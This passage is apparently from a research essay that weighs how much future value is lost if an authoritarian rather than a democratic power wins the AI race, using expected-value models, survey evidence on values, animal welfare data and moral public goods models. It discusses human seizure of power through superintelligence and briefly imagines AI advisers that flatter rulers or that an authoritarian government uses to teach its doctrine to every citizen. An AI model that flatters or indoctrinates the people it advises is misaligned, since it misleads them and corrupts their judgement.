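L falls quickly once abundance is worth something. It gets close to 80% only if abundance is almost worthless and the two winners' chances differ fivefold. If both had a 2% chance, L would be zero in every row. *No Easy Eutopia* therefore supports preferring a democratic winner only if people under such a winner would be more likely to aim at the best futures than under an authoritarian one.

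Someone undecided between the two moral views has to average V_D and V_A across the views and calculate L from those averages, rather than average the two losses of 5% and 80%. With equal confidence in both views, V_D is 0.525 and V_A is 0.46, so L is only 12%. This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on both views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is implausible when one of the views is linear. If astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than they had thought, this method would cut the linear view's influence on decisions about familiar things to a billionth, when the discovery should if anything increase it. L rises to 44% if the stakes are ten times as high on the view that counts only near-best futures, and to 79% if they are a thousand times as high. There is no agreed way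 to choose the multiplier.

### Futures worse than extinction

All of these cases assume that the worst possible result is a worthless future. Suppose instead that an authoritarian winner has a 5% chance of bringing a future worth −1, which is as bad as the best feasible future is good, and otherwise brings one worth 0.05. Then

V_A = 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0025

Against a V_D of 0.10, L is just over 100%. Without the terrible possibility it would be 50%.

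The result depends heavily on how much weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Baumann called this weight the "N-ratio" and thought that disagreements about very bad futures were partly about it and partly about the facts. MacAskill puts the ratio at around 4 to 10. If the terrible future is worth −10, a 0.5% chance of it is enough to bring V_A down to zero in this example, compared with nearly 5% if it is worth −1.

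A democratic winner could also bring about a terrible future. If a democratic win has a 1% chance of a future worth −10 and otherwise leads to one worth 0.10, its expected value, V_D, is slightly below zero. The loss from an authoritarian win can then be measured only as an absolute difference, because a fraction of a negative V_D would be meaningless.

Althaus argues that democracies are safer because they have to evade their own safeguards to commit atrocities. The CIA, for example, had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public, and the government later declassified many of the documents. He attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. Some of these classifications are debatable, as he acknowledges, and deaths are an imperfect measure of suffering, but the difference is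 large enough to suggest that V_A has the worse tail. It is no reason to expect a democracy to remain safer after capture, when the safeguards would be gone.

In Forethought's essay on human takeover, Tom Davidson gives a reason for hope even if the person who seizes the world is unusually callous. Cruel people often mistreat others to get something, and a ruler who already has everything would have less need to. This resembles the welfare argument, but it doesn't apply to a vengeful ruler, who wants others to suffer for its own sake and whose power makes that suffering easier to inflict.

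Two commenters on Forethought's essay disagreed about whether an unchecked ruler would be as bad as extinction. The first imagined a ruler replacing almost everyone with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. The second replied that once people are physically comfortable, most of what they want involves other people, whether love or having everyone cower, so a ruler would keep humans around. That makes extinction less likely, but the survivors' lives might still not be worth living. The second commenter also thought that almost nothing short of eternal torture could be as bad as extinction, because survivors might one day recover. Recovery would be impossible if the ruler's dominance were permanent.

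Some ordinary people, like some rulers, wish for eternal punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes more fully the six-country survey that Althaus cited in his exchange with Wei Dai. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met the test for consistent endorsement of the statement about creating hell, compared with 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Figures for two similar questions were mostly lower, and China seems to have been at or near the bottom of its group on all three.

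Recruitment may explain part of the difference between China and the United States. The researchers recruited their American and British respondents mainly through the survey platform Prolific, and the others through another platform, Positly. On Prolific, 39% of Americans were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% on Positly, which is much closer to the share in representative surveys. People who reported stronger devotion to their religion were somewhat more likely to want a hell, so a more typical American sample might have shown more support for one. Neither platform provides a representative sample of any country.

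The survey answers may also mean less than they seem to. Before the researchers checked for consistency, 51–57% of the Chinese, Pakistani, Saudi and Turkish samples agreed that we should create hell, but many then gave answers inconsistent with that. The researchers suspect that some people read the question quickly and were only expressing their dislike of evil. But they point out that powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey. Under a democratic winner, a minority could create hell without majority support if the law let it do as it liked with its own share.

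## Would moral reflection go further under a democratic winner?

A society is unlikely to hit a narrow target by accident. If near-best futures are rare, some people will have to work out what one would be like and then aim at it. They would do so through moral reflection, the process by which people revise their moral views through argument, evidence and experience. The argument that reflection favours a democratic winner has four steps:

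1. Present moral values are probably mistaken or incomplete.
2. Correcting them requires people to be free to disagree, to try other ways of living, and to act on what they learn.
3. Democracies protect these freedoms better than authoritarian states do.
4. A democratic winner is therefore more likely to reach a near-best future.

The first step is hard to deny, since almost every past society accepted practices that now look monstrous. The fourth step is the weakest, because it follows only if people who reflect freely tend to reach the right view and then act on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that most of them probably would not.

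### From Mill to epistemic democracy

The second step comes largely from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. The opinion might be true, or partly true, and even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they reject it. Mill also wanted people to experiment with different ways of living, so that others could see the results.

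But Mill was defending liberty, and he feared that democratic majorities would suppress unusual opinions through social pressure. He even thought despotism acceptable for peoples he considered barbarians. His argument would favour a tolerant autocracy over an intolerant democracy, though free elections are hard to hold where nobody may criticise the government.

Later philosophers defended democracy itself by arguing that it tends to make better decisions. One such defence uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises to about 99.9%. But if a widespread moral blind spot leaves each voter with only a 45% chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with 1,001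 voters it almost certainly will be.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore puts more weight on discussion among people who think differently. Such a group can solve a problem better than a group of the most able individuals, because able people with similar training get stuck in the same places. The mathematical model behind this claim assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, but in moral disputes people often disagree about that.

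Elizabeth Anderson's "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006) treats policies as experiments. The people a policy hurts know most about its failures, and elections, protests and a free press let them report what they know. In later work on the abolition of slavery, she argued that power distorts the moral views of those who hold it. Slaveholders were unlikely to reason their way to abolition without opposition from enslaved people and their allies. If she is right, a winner of the AI race that nobody can challenge would have trouble discovering its own moral mistakes.

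The argument takes a different form depending on whether there are moral facts. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, a ruler could be wrong about what makes a future good. The truth may look strange to people of every current ideology, so a society that lets people defend strange ideas has a better chance of finding it.

Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, but they can still say that people make mistakes by their own standards. Someone might hold inconsistent values, or want something only because of a false belief. On this view, democracy would help more people discover what they would value after careful thought. But a dictator might also reflect carefully and build exactly the future he wants, which could be near-best by his standards and almost worthless by everyone else's. For an anti-realist, how much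 value would be lost if an authoritarian rather than a democratic state won depends partly on whose values are used to measure it.

### Do democracies change people's values?

Researchers can't assign governments to countries at random, so they compare the morals of countries as they are. The main source is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about 100 countries since 1981. Welzel (2021) used it in *Why the Future Is Democratic* to study what he calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom and equal opportunity over deference and conformity. Countries where these values are widespread tend to be democracies.

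Welzel thinks emancipative values come before democracy. In his view, education and rising incomes teach people to think for themselves, who then demand a say in government. Chile, Czechoslovakia and South Africa were among the autocracies of the 1970s and 1980s whose people held unusually emancipative values, and all of them later became democracies. Culture matters too, since culture zones account for about 70% of the variation in how democratic countries are. Welzel concedes that these correlations do not establish what causes what.

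The reflection argument works only if democracy changes values. If wealth changes values and those values then bring democracy, democratic institutions aren't the cause of their citizens' enlightened values. In *Democracy by demand?*, Dahlum and Knutsen tested for effects in both directions. They used five survey waves from 1981 to 2009, estimated values for the years between surveys, and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of things that hardly change, such as a country's colonial past. With this method, they found no sign that liberal values produce democracy. They did find that a long history of democracy made values more liberal, and this result held up in many versions of the analysis. The effect of a country's current level of democracy was less reliable.

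Germany illustrates the slow learning that Dahlum and Knutsen have in mind. The share of people who thought that most people could be trusted rose from 19% in West Germany in 1959–60 to 45% in Germany in 2013. Dahlum and Knutsen also cite research on politicians in East and West Germany, who shared a culture before the war and came to hold different values under different governments. But West Germany also became much richer than East Germany, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of democracy.

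This is the best statistical support for the third step, but it measures moral reflection only loosely. The index combines trust, happiness, tolerance of homosexuality, desire for political liberty and willingness to sign a petition. Happiness is not a moral view, and signing a petition is safer in a democracy. A rise in liberal values is also not obviously moral progress. People brought up with modern values will tend to think that history has been moving in the right direction. As Forethought points out, total utilitarians, who want as much happiness in the world as possible, could regard the fall in family size as a terrible loss. If American women had gone on having four children each, over a billion people would now be enjoying the country's prosperity.

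Wealth remains a serious rival explanation. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries and found that countries with similar incomes have had similar values for 40 years. If wealth makes people liberal, the enormous wealth that AI could create might also liberalise an authoritarian winner's subjects, though a secure ruler could ignore them. But wealth and liberal values may be linked because liberal societies have done better economically, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

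Countries differ surprisingly little on a more direct measure of moral concern. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, asked 6,665 people at 41 universities how much moral concern they had for 30 kinds of people, animals and natural things, including relatives, villains and plants. Scores could range from 0 to 90 and averaged about 46. The respondent's country explained only about 4% of the variation, so two people from the same country differed almost as much as two from different countries. Any effect of regime, wealth or culture on national averages is part of that 4%. University students may be unusually alike across the world, but the result suggests that people with wide moral concern live under every kind of government, though their ability to act on it varies more.

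### Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China

Taiwan and mainland China share much of their culture, so comparing them helps separate the effects of culture from those of government. Taiwan lived under martial law until 1987 and first elected its president directly in 1996. But it was more than twice as rich per person as the mainland when the World Values Survey polled both in 2018–19. Adding Hong Kong, which was richer still, makes the comparison more useful. Hong Kong has never chosen its government in free elections, but in 2018 it still had independent courts and a fairly free press.

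In *Do China, Hong Kong, and Taiwan Mirror the Global "Liberal Women, Conservative Men" Divide?*, Sie (2024) compared the survey's answers about women and divorce. Between 40% and 50% of mainland men thought men made better political leaders. In Taiwan and Hong Kong, only about 20% thought so, even among the generation born between 1956 and 1965. The table shows how many people born after 1990 rated divorce at 6 or more on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

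| Place | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 60% | about 50% |
| Taiwan | 59% | 35% |
| Mainland China | 36% | 20% |

Mainland men born after 1990 were less accepting of divorce than the generation before them, 31% of whom rated it 6 or higher. Culture alone cannot explain the gap between Taiwan and the mainland. Elections alone cannot explain it either, because people in Hong Kong had no elections and were at least as liberal as people in Taiwan. Wealth and civil liberties both fit the pattern, but three places are too few to separate their effects.

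The order of events in Taiwan is more informative. The Awakening Foundation, a leading feminist group, began under martial law in 1982. According to Sie, women's groups then campaigned in the 1990s to remove the preference for men from civil law, reform marital property and pass a law against domestic violence. Dissent therefore started before democracy, but democracy made it easier to turn dissent into law. Public opinion moved more slowly. Dahlum and Knutsen list Taiwan among the countries that became far more democratic between the early 1990s and early 2000s without any change in their people's values, as measured by the index.

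In *Comparison of the Democratic Concepts of the People in Mainland China and Taiwan*, Wu and Xiao (2021) found similar support for democracy in both places. Taiwanese people believed more strongly in participation and pluralism, but the two populations differed less on equality, freedom and checks on power. When asked whether democracy was preferable to other kinds of government, 25% of mainlanders did not answer, compared with 3% of Taiwanese. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have been cautious about answering.

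Same-sex marriage is Taiwan's best-known recent reform, and voters opposed it. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that limiting marriage to a man and a woman was unconstitutional, and gave the government two years to act. In a 2018 referendum, 72% voted to keep the traditional definition in the civil code. The legislature complied with the court in 2019 by passing a law separate from the code. Mainland China legalised homosexuality in 1997 and stopped classifying it as a mental disorder in 2001, according to Asia Times.

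Unelected judges made this change, which critics of the reflection argument can cite against it. But independent courts are part of what makes a state democratic, and judges who can defy the government may protect a minority that voters would not. The case is harder to reconcile with epistemic defences of democracy that rely on the judgement of majorities.

### Slavery and the freedom to campaign

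Elections played a smaller part than people often suppose in the abolition of slavery, the usual example of moral progress through argument. When the British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, only a few percent of the population could vote. But campaigners could publish pamphlets, hold meetings and send petitions, and about 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792. Fewer than one man in five could vote even in 1833, when Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire soon after a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica.

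The United States let most white men vote, yet it abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war. Tsar Alexander II, an autocrat, freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861. Many other countries gave up slavery under pressure from the British Empire rather than through free reflection by their own people.

Autocrats can therefore make great moral improvements, sometimes sooner than democracies, but they can also undo them. France's revolutionary government abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. Democracies reverse reforms too, but their campaigners can keep trying to persuade millions of people instead of depending on a single ruler, as they might under an autocracy.

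A defender of democracy could rightly reply that the American South was no democracy for the people it enslaved. The usual remedy was to give excluded people a voice, but Forethought doubts that this will work for many future moral questions. Future people who might never exist cannot protest. Companies might design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, but that servitude could still be wrong.

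### Animals, who cannot vote

Animals are the clearest present example of beings who cannot campaign for themselves, and democracies have treated them badly. Factory farming developed after 1900, largely in the United States and western Europe, and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Direct votes on farm animal welfare have had mixed results. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming, though Swiss law was already strict.

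Authoritarian states may still do worse. World Animal Protection's *Animal welfare matters* summarises the campaign group's index, which grades the animal protection laws of 50 countries from A to G. No country got an A. Sweden, Austria and the United Kingdom did best, while Iran and Belarus lacked even a basic legal framework. The difference between the two leading AI powers is much smaller. World Animal Protection (2020) gave the United States a D, below Mexico and India, and 24/7 Tempo reports an E for China.

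Holst and Martens, in *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, used the 2014 edition of the index to compare 48 countries. They measured democracy on a scale from −10 to 10 and controlled for income, general civic activism and the number of animal protection groups relative to a country's size. Each extra point on the democracy scale raised the odds of a better grade by 44%. Doubling the number of animal groups raised the odds by 91%, while income had no significant effect. At 44% per point, moving from the least to the most democratic country in the sample would multiply the odds by about 500, which is too large to believe. Only five of the countries were clearly autocratic, and the sample may have been too small to show a real effect of income.

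A larger study, *Animals in world society* (Zapp, Frank and Marques, 2022), found less evidence that democracy matters. It examined when countries began to recognise animals in law as beings with their own interests, which 42 had done by 2020. Countries that had ratified more human rights treaties and had closer ties to international animal protection groups did so sooner. Adding a measure of democracy hardly changed the results. But democracy overlaps with ratifying human rights treaties, so the treaty measure may have hidden an effect of democracy.

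Both studies concern law, and a country's laws can make its treatment of animals look better than it is. Zapp and colleagues quote a civil code in authoritarian Azerbaijan under which animals are not tangible property, and a Turkish law under which all animals are born equal, but both countries still farm animals. The evidence on animals mildly supports the idea that democracies extend moral concern further, but the difference between a D and an E is a weak basis for predicting who would treat trillions of digital minds well.

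### Voters, rulers and their AI advisers

People who are free to reflect on moral questions won't necessarily do so. One vote rarely decides an election, so voters have little reason to study a difficult moral question, and many vote as their friends do. Forethought suspects that most people today would be confused by the idea of discovering what is truly good, or would expect their present views to survive any amount of thought. A contented majority might even make those views permanent.

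The best reply is that moral change has never required most people to be philosophers. A few Quakers opposed slavery long before the public did, and they needed only enough freedom to organise and, eventually, enough people who would listen. A democracy would therefore gain little from its dissidents if nobody else changed their mind.

AI might make moral reflection much easier. It could find factual errors and inconsistencies in a person's moral views, and work through arguments that no human has considered. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years. Such help could benefit an authoritarian winner more than a democratic one, because a dictator starts with worse advice. An AI model could give a dictator advice that officials would be too afraid for themselves or their families to give.

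Under a dictator, moral reflection would go further only if the dictator wanted it to. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a plan rather than whether it is wrong. Rulers and voters could both choose AI advisers in the same way, and a flattering adviser would make either more confident. A democracy has the advantage that many people choose their advisers. If 5% of citizens wanted candid advice, they could argue with the other 95%, whereas an authoritarian government could make every citizen's AI teach its doctrine. This advantage would shrink if a few companies supplied everyone's advisers.

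Good advice may also fail to persuade, because an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought might mean nothing to them now. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

### Would free people end up agreeing?

Even if a democratic winner overcame all these problems and everyone reflected freely with excellent advice, people might still come to want very different futures. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of both, disagreements like the one over happiness machines will matter more. People also agree partly because no one has reflected much. Their views could move further apart as they reflect more, just as two people who leave the same spot in different directions get further apart as they walk.

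Surveys show that countries' values can diverge even as they trade and communicate more. Jackson and Medvedev found that national averages had diverged since 1981 on 27 of the 40 values they studied. Differences between countries over whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. This is only weak evidence about free reflection, because the countries differed greatly in wealth, religion and freedom, but it counts against assuming that modern life will bring everyone to the same view.

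If moral realism is true, there are moral truths that people could converge on through reflection, but these may be so unlike what people want that they refuse to follow them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right necessarily motivates a person to do it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would make them give up what they enjoy. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth without changing what they do, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

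If anti-realism is true, what is good depends on people's own values, and nothing guarantees that those values will agree. Even two people who both become total utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. The range of possible experiences may be vast and include many that no human could have, and the preferences humans share are too vague to pick out the same one. People would also differ in how they reflect, such as how much they trust their first intuitions or how far they let their values change.

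For this reason, Forethought doubts the common view that humans would agree after reflection while aliens and AIs would not. If anything can bring people to so precise an answer, it is probably outside human nature, such as overwhelmingly strong arguments for one moral view. Those arguments should also persuade a dictator who listened to them. Several people who read drafts of the essay thought that a global dictator, under good conditions, would discover what makes the future valuable and mostly achieve it. Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who still disagree.

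Convergence therefore affects the regime loss in two ways. Suppose a democratic winner has a 50% chance of reflecting well, an authoritarian winner has a 10% chance, and whoever reflects well has a 20% chance of agreeing on the right view and acting on it. Their chances of a near-best future are 10% and 2%, as in the earlier example. The table shows what happens if reflection is less likely to succeed, assuming there is no other route to a near-best future.

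| Chance that good reflection succeeds | Near-best future under a democratic winner | Near-best future under an authoritarian winner | L if only near-best futures count | L if ordinary abundance is worth 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 80% | 38% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 80% | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 80% | 7% |

If only near-best futures count, L stays at 80% because both winners' chances shrink by the same factor, but the absolute gap falls from 8 points to 0.8. If ordinary abundance also has some value, L falls too, because reflection adds little to what either winner would achieve without it. If good AI advice raised the authoritarian winner's chance of reflecting well from 10% to 40%, while the chance of success stayed at 20%, L would be 20% even for someone who counts only near-best futures.

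## Does more value follow when more people share power?

People who never agree about what makes a future good may still want some of the same things. One person might mainly want monuments to their family and another might mainly want to spread their religion, while both care a little that nobody tortures animals. If enough people care a little, they may all prefer to fund the shared aim together, although none of them would fund it alone. A sole ruler who cares just as little might leave it unfunded, because nobody else would share the expense.

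A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Milton Friedman described the problem with funding such goods in 1962, when he wrote that he would benefit from the relief of poverty whoever paid for it, so people might gladly contribute provided everyone else did. Paul Christiano gave the idea its current name in *Moral public goods*, a 2020 LessWrong post that imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. No noble cares enough about the peasants to give them money on his own, but every noble would like all the nobles to give.

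### Three ways to spend $100 trillion

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) turns this into a model of how people might spend the enormous wealth that AI could create. Everyone has the same utility function, a formula for how well things go by that person's own standards:

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what a person spends on basics, meaning food, shelter and luxuries for themselves. The square root makes each extra dollar of basics worth less than the one before. y is spending on private projects that only this person values, such as simulated copies of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on something they all value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Neither y nor g has diminishing returns, so for each, the billionth dollar adds as much as the first. The person values a dollar spent on their private projects 5 billion times as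 much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

Suppose the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people. If a single ruler owns everything and has already spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to the ruler's utility. This falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of private projects, when x reaches 400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. The shared good gets nothing, because a dollar spent on it would always add far less.

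If everyone owns an equal share, each person has $10,000. Without coordination, each reasons as the ruler did and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. In total, $4 trillion goes to basics and $96 trillion to private projects, and again nobody pays for the shared good.

Now suppose that people can bind one another to contribute to the shared good, for example by voting for a tax. If everyone pays one more dollar, the tax raises $10 billion, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to each person's utility. This is twice what a dollar spent on private projects adds, so people spend nothing on private projects. They buy basics until the utility of another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05, which happens at $100 each. In total, people spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

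The tax raises each person's utility, judged by their own standards, from 260 to 505. But a person who dodged the tax while everyone else paid would get 755, so good intentions are unlikely to be enough.

The result depends on the size of the group. When N people coordinate, each dollar a person gives up buys N dollars of the shared good, so the deal is worthwhile only if N exceeds the ratio of the value a person places on a dollar of private spending to the value they place on a dollar of the shared good. In this example the ratio is 0.025 / (5 × 10⁻¹²), or 5 billion, so four billion people would spend nothing on the shared good even if they coordinated perfectly. Real people differ in how much they care about the shared good, so a real threshold would be less abrupt.

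### Committees, parties and electorates

Nobody knows what the ratio would be. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. Its follow-up, *The value of moral diversity*, says a ratio much above a million is unlikely. At higher ratios, people's preference for the shared good would be hard to tell apart from no preference at all, and people who cared so little about it could probably find a better deal with a smaller group.

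The table applies three ratios to groups that might control the winner of the AI race. China's Politburo Standing Committee has seven members, the Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million, the United States has about 245 million eligible voters, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. "Yes" means the group would fund the shared good if its members could coordinate.

| Who shares power | Number of people | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1 million | Ratio of 1 billion |
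|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole ruler | 1 | No | No | No |
| Committee | 7 | No | No | No |
| Ruling party | 100 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| US electorate | 245 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| All humanity | 8.3 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The party and the electorate match in every column. They would differ only if the ratio lay between 100 million and 245 million. If the ratio were equally likely to fall in each tenfold step from 1 to 10 billion, the chance of that would be about 4%, and the chance that it was too high for the committee but low enough for the party would be about 72%. In this model, moving from one ruler to many is therefore much more likely to change the result than moving between two large states whose people all share power.

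The members of an authoritarian party usually do not share power. An ordinary member of the Chinese Communist Party has no vote on how the government spends its money, so the relevant number might be one (the general secretary), seven (the Politburo Standing Committee) or about two hundred (the full members of the Central Committee). Two hundred people would be enough at a ratio of 100 but not at a ratio of a million. The American figure of 245 million may also be too high. If a few companies owned most of the wealth that AI produced and voters could not tax it, far fewer people would decide how to use it, and capture would reduce the number further.

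To calculate the regime loss, L, we need a value for each kind of spending. Suppose a future devoted to the shared good is worth 0.50 and one devoted to private projects is worth 0.02. L is then 96% if a sole ruler wins instead of an electorate that coordinates. If the authoritarian winner is a party whose members actually decide together, L is zero at every ratio in the table.

An American electorate would also leave out about 97% of humanity. At a ratio of a billion, this alone would stop it from funding a good that humanity would fund. At lower ratios, the exclusion affects which goods get funded. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a nationalist who values a dollar spent on private projects at 1, a dollar of benefit to their nation at 0.01, and a dollar of the universal good at 0.0001. In a world of 10 billion people, a deal with a billion fellow nationalists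 is worth 10 million to this person for each dollar they pay (1 billion × 0.01), while a deal with everyone is worth 1 million (10 billion × 0.0001), so the nationalist joins the national deal.

The problem is worse when a single nation holds all the power. Every voter is then a compatriot, so the national good has as many potential contributors as the universal good, and it wins if people prefer it even slightly. Sharing power with the rest of humanity would multiply the potential contributors to the universal good by about 34. That would lead Americans who preferred the national good by a factor of 10 to support the universal good instead, but not those who preferred it by a factor of 100. Even with excellent coordination, an American winner could end up filling the galaxies with an idealised America, and a Chinese winner could do the same with an idealised China.

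If the world stayed divided, countries would also have trouble coordinating with one another. Christiano suggests that voters who cared equally about themselves, their country and the world might send only 10% of their redistribution abroad, even though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%.

### Why spreading wealth is not enough

The model's middle case, in which people own equal shares and fund nothing together, suggests that a free country with widely owned wealth might not solve the problem. Forethought hoped at first that AI would let people make voluntary deals instead of relying on taxes. The most obvious such deal is an assurance contract, in which each person promises to pay only if enough others do. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal makes the contract fail. Lowering the requirement to 90% of people gives each person a reason to refuse and let the others pay.

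Forethought calculated how often a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign would succeed among 100 million people. If they valued the shared good 0.1% as much as private projects, the contract would succeed 99% of the time. If they valued it 0.001% as much, it would succeed only 0.001% of the time, even though each signer would get $900 worth of benefit for $1. A tax would work easily in the second case, because people would value private projects 100,000 times as much as the shared good, and the group is a thousand times larger than that ratio. Advanced technology might also let people avoid paying by altering their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, since nobody would then have a reason to include them in the deal.

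Spreading wealth among people who can't coordinate can be worse than leaving it with a dictator. Suppose that both private projects and the shared good have diminishing returns, with u = √x + 0.1√g, where x now covers all of a person's private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. A sole ruler would spend about 1% of the total on the shared good. A million people sharing the same wealth would spend 99.99% of it on the shared good if they coordinated, but only about one part in 100 million if they didn't, because each would still have private wants that the ruler would already have met.

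A democratic winner therefore needs both broadly shared power and a government that can tax. Authoritarian states can usually tax, but their taxpayers have no way to decide how the money is spent.

### What if the ruler runs out of things to want?

The sole ruler does so badly in the original model because it assumes that private projects never lose their appeal. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a LessWrong post, takes nearly the opposite view of human nature. It gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good outcomes if one person securely controls ASI, partly because that person could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and one person can enjoy only a limited number of galaxies. Like the welfare argument, it argues that security would make a ruler less cruel, and it adds that the ruler would gradually become a better person.

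Forethought's model can represent the part about generosity. If a person wants only a fixed amount for private use, a ruler takes that amount and devotes everything else to the shared good. A hundred million people might each insist on satisfying their own wants first, so the ruler could give slightly more than they would. When the resources are galaxies, the difference is trivial and L is close to zero.

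But many desires have no natural limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that someone could want ever more blissful copies of themselves, more shrines to their image, or more galaxies simply to own them. A ruler without rivals would at least have no need to outdo anyone else. The post's 90–99% figure also rests on its writer's own judgement about psychology and leaves a 1–10% chance of very bad outcomes.

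Neither picture fits very well with how people spend money today. People tend to give a fixed share of their resources to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they had thought. Very rich people are not obviously different. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would yield at a 5% annual return. If people keep to fixed shares, neither a tax deal nor a wider spread of power changes how much goes to shared goods. A ruler who gave 6% would fund as much as a billion people who each gave 6%, and this source of regime loss would disappear.

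### When the shared goal is a bad one

The model measures how much of their resources people devote to things they all value, but those things may not be good. People might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to keep most of space as an empty nature reserve. If the private projects they gave up would have contained some happy people, coordinating would make the future worse. An electorate that kept galaxies empty could do worse than a dictator who filled them with happy copies of himself, which would make L negative.

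Forethought doubts that such cases would dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. If there are moral facts, many people might also care at least slightly about whatever is impartially best, which would make it an unusually popular cause. A less dramatic failure seems more likely, given human nature. People may all prefer minds like their own and spend resources on societies of happy humans, when other kinds of mind could get far more joy or freedom from the same resources. A ruling party, a national electorate and humanity as a whole could all make this mistake.

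Even a dictator might pay for goods that many others value. In a discussion of *How to make the future better*, a commenter objected that MacAskill's point about dictators having no one to trade with ignored deals between beings who can never meet or communicate. Such deals could rest on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that the universe, or a collection of universes, may contain vast numbers of agents who reason alike, so that one agent's choice is evidence of what the others choose. A dictator who accepted this could treat spending a dollar on something they all value as evidence that the others were doing the same, which might make it a better buy than any private project.

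This would lower L, since a dictator would no longer need fellow citizens to share the cost of the shared good. It would also help ordinary owners, because people who took their own choice as evidence of everyone else's would have no reason to leave the funding to others. But it requires a ruler who accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and believes that enough distant counterparts exist. Few politicians seem likely to hold these views at first, though an AI adviser might argue for them.

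### Moral trade

People who want entirely different things can also gain by trading. In moral trade, each side gives up something it cares about less in return for something it cares about more. In Forethought's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

Such deals could be enormously valuable on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A few people who cared about digital minds could also pay everyone else to treat them well, if good treatment cost little. AI could make these deals easier to find and enforce.

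Trade helps much less when people all want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. If two people had a galaxy each, and one wanted blissful societies while the other wanted free ones, they might agree to build societies that were both. But even if these societies satisfied both people almost perfectly, each person would get only about twice what they could have achieved alone. A hundredfold gain would require one kind of society that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

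*The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to estimate how many people need to share power for trade to work. Most people in the model care little about distant galaxies. A few, called bodhisattvas, want to use those galaxies in the best possible way, and a few rivals want to use them for something incompatible. These two groups trade with everyone else for the distant galaxies, giving up little in return, and divide them in proportion to their numbers. The value of the future is the share of those galaxies that goes to the bodhisattvas.

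Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected share is 0.01% under a sole ruler and about 0.07% under a committee of seven. It rises to 43% when 10,000 people share power and levels off at 50%, so a party of 100 million and an electorate of 245 million again do equally well. The figures for small groups are low because this example assumes bodhisattvas are rare. Forethought's very rough range is from one person in a million to one in four. At one in four, a committee of seven would have an 87% chance of including at least one bodhisattva. A real committee would have a smaller chance if its members had risen through the same party and thought alike.

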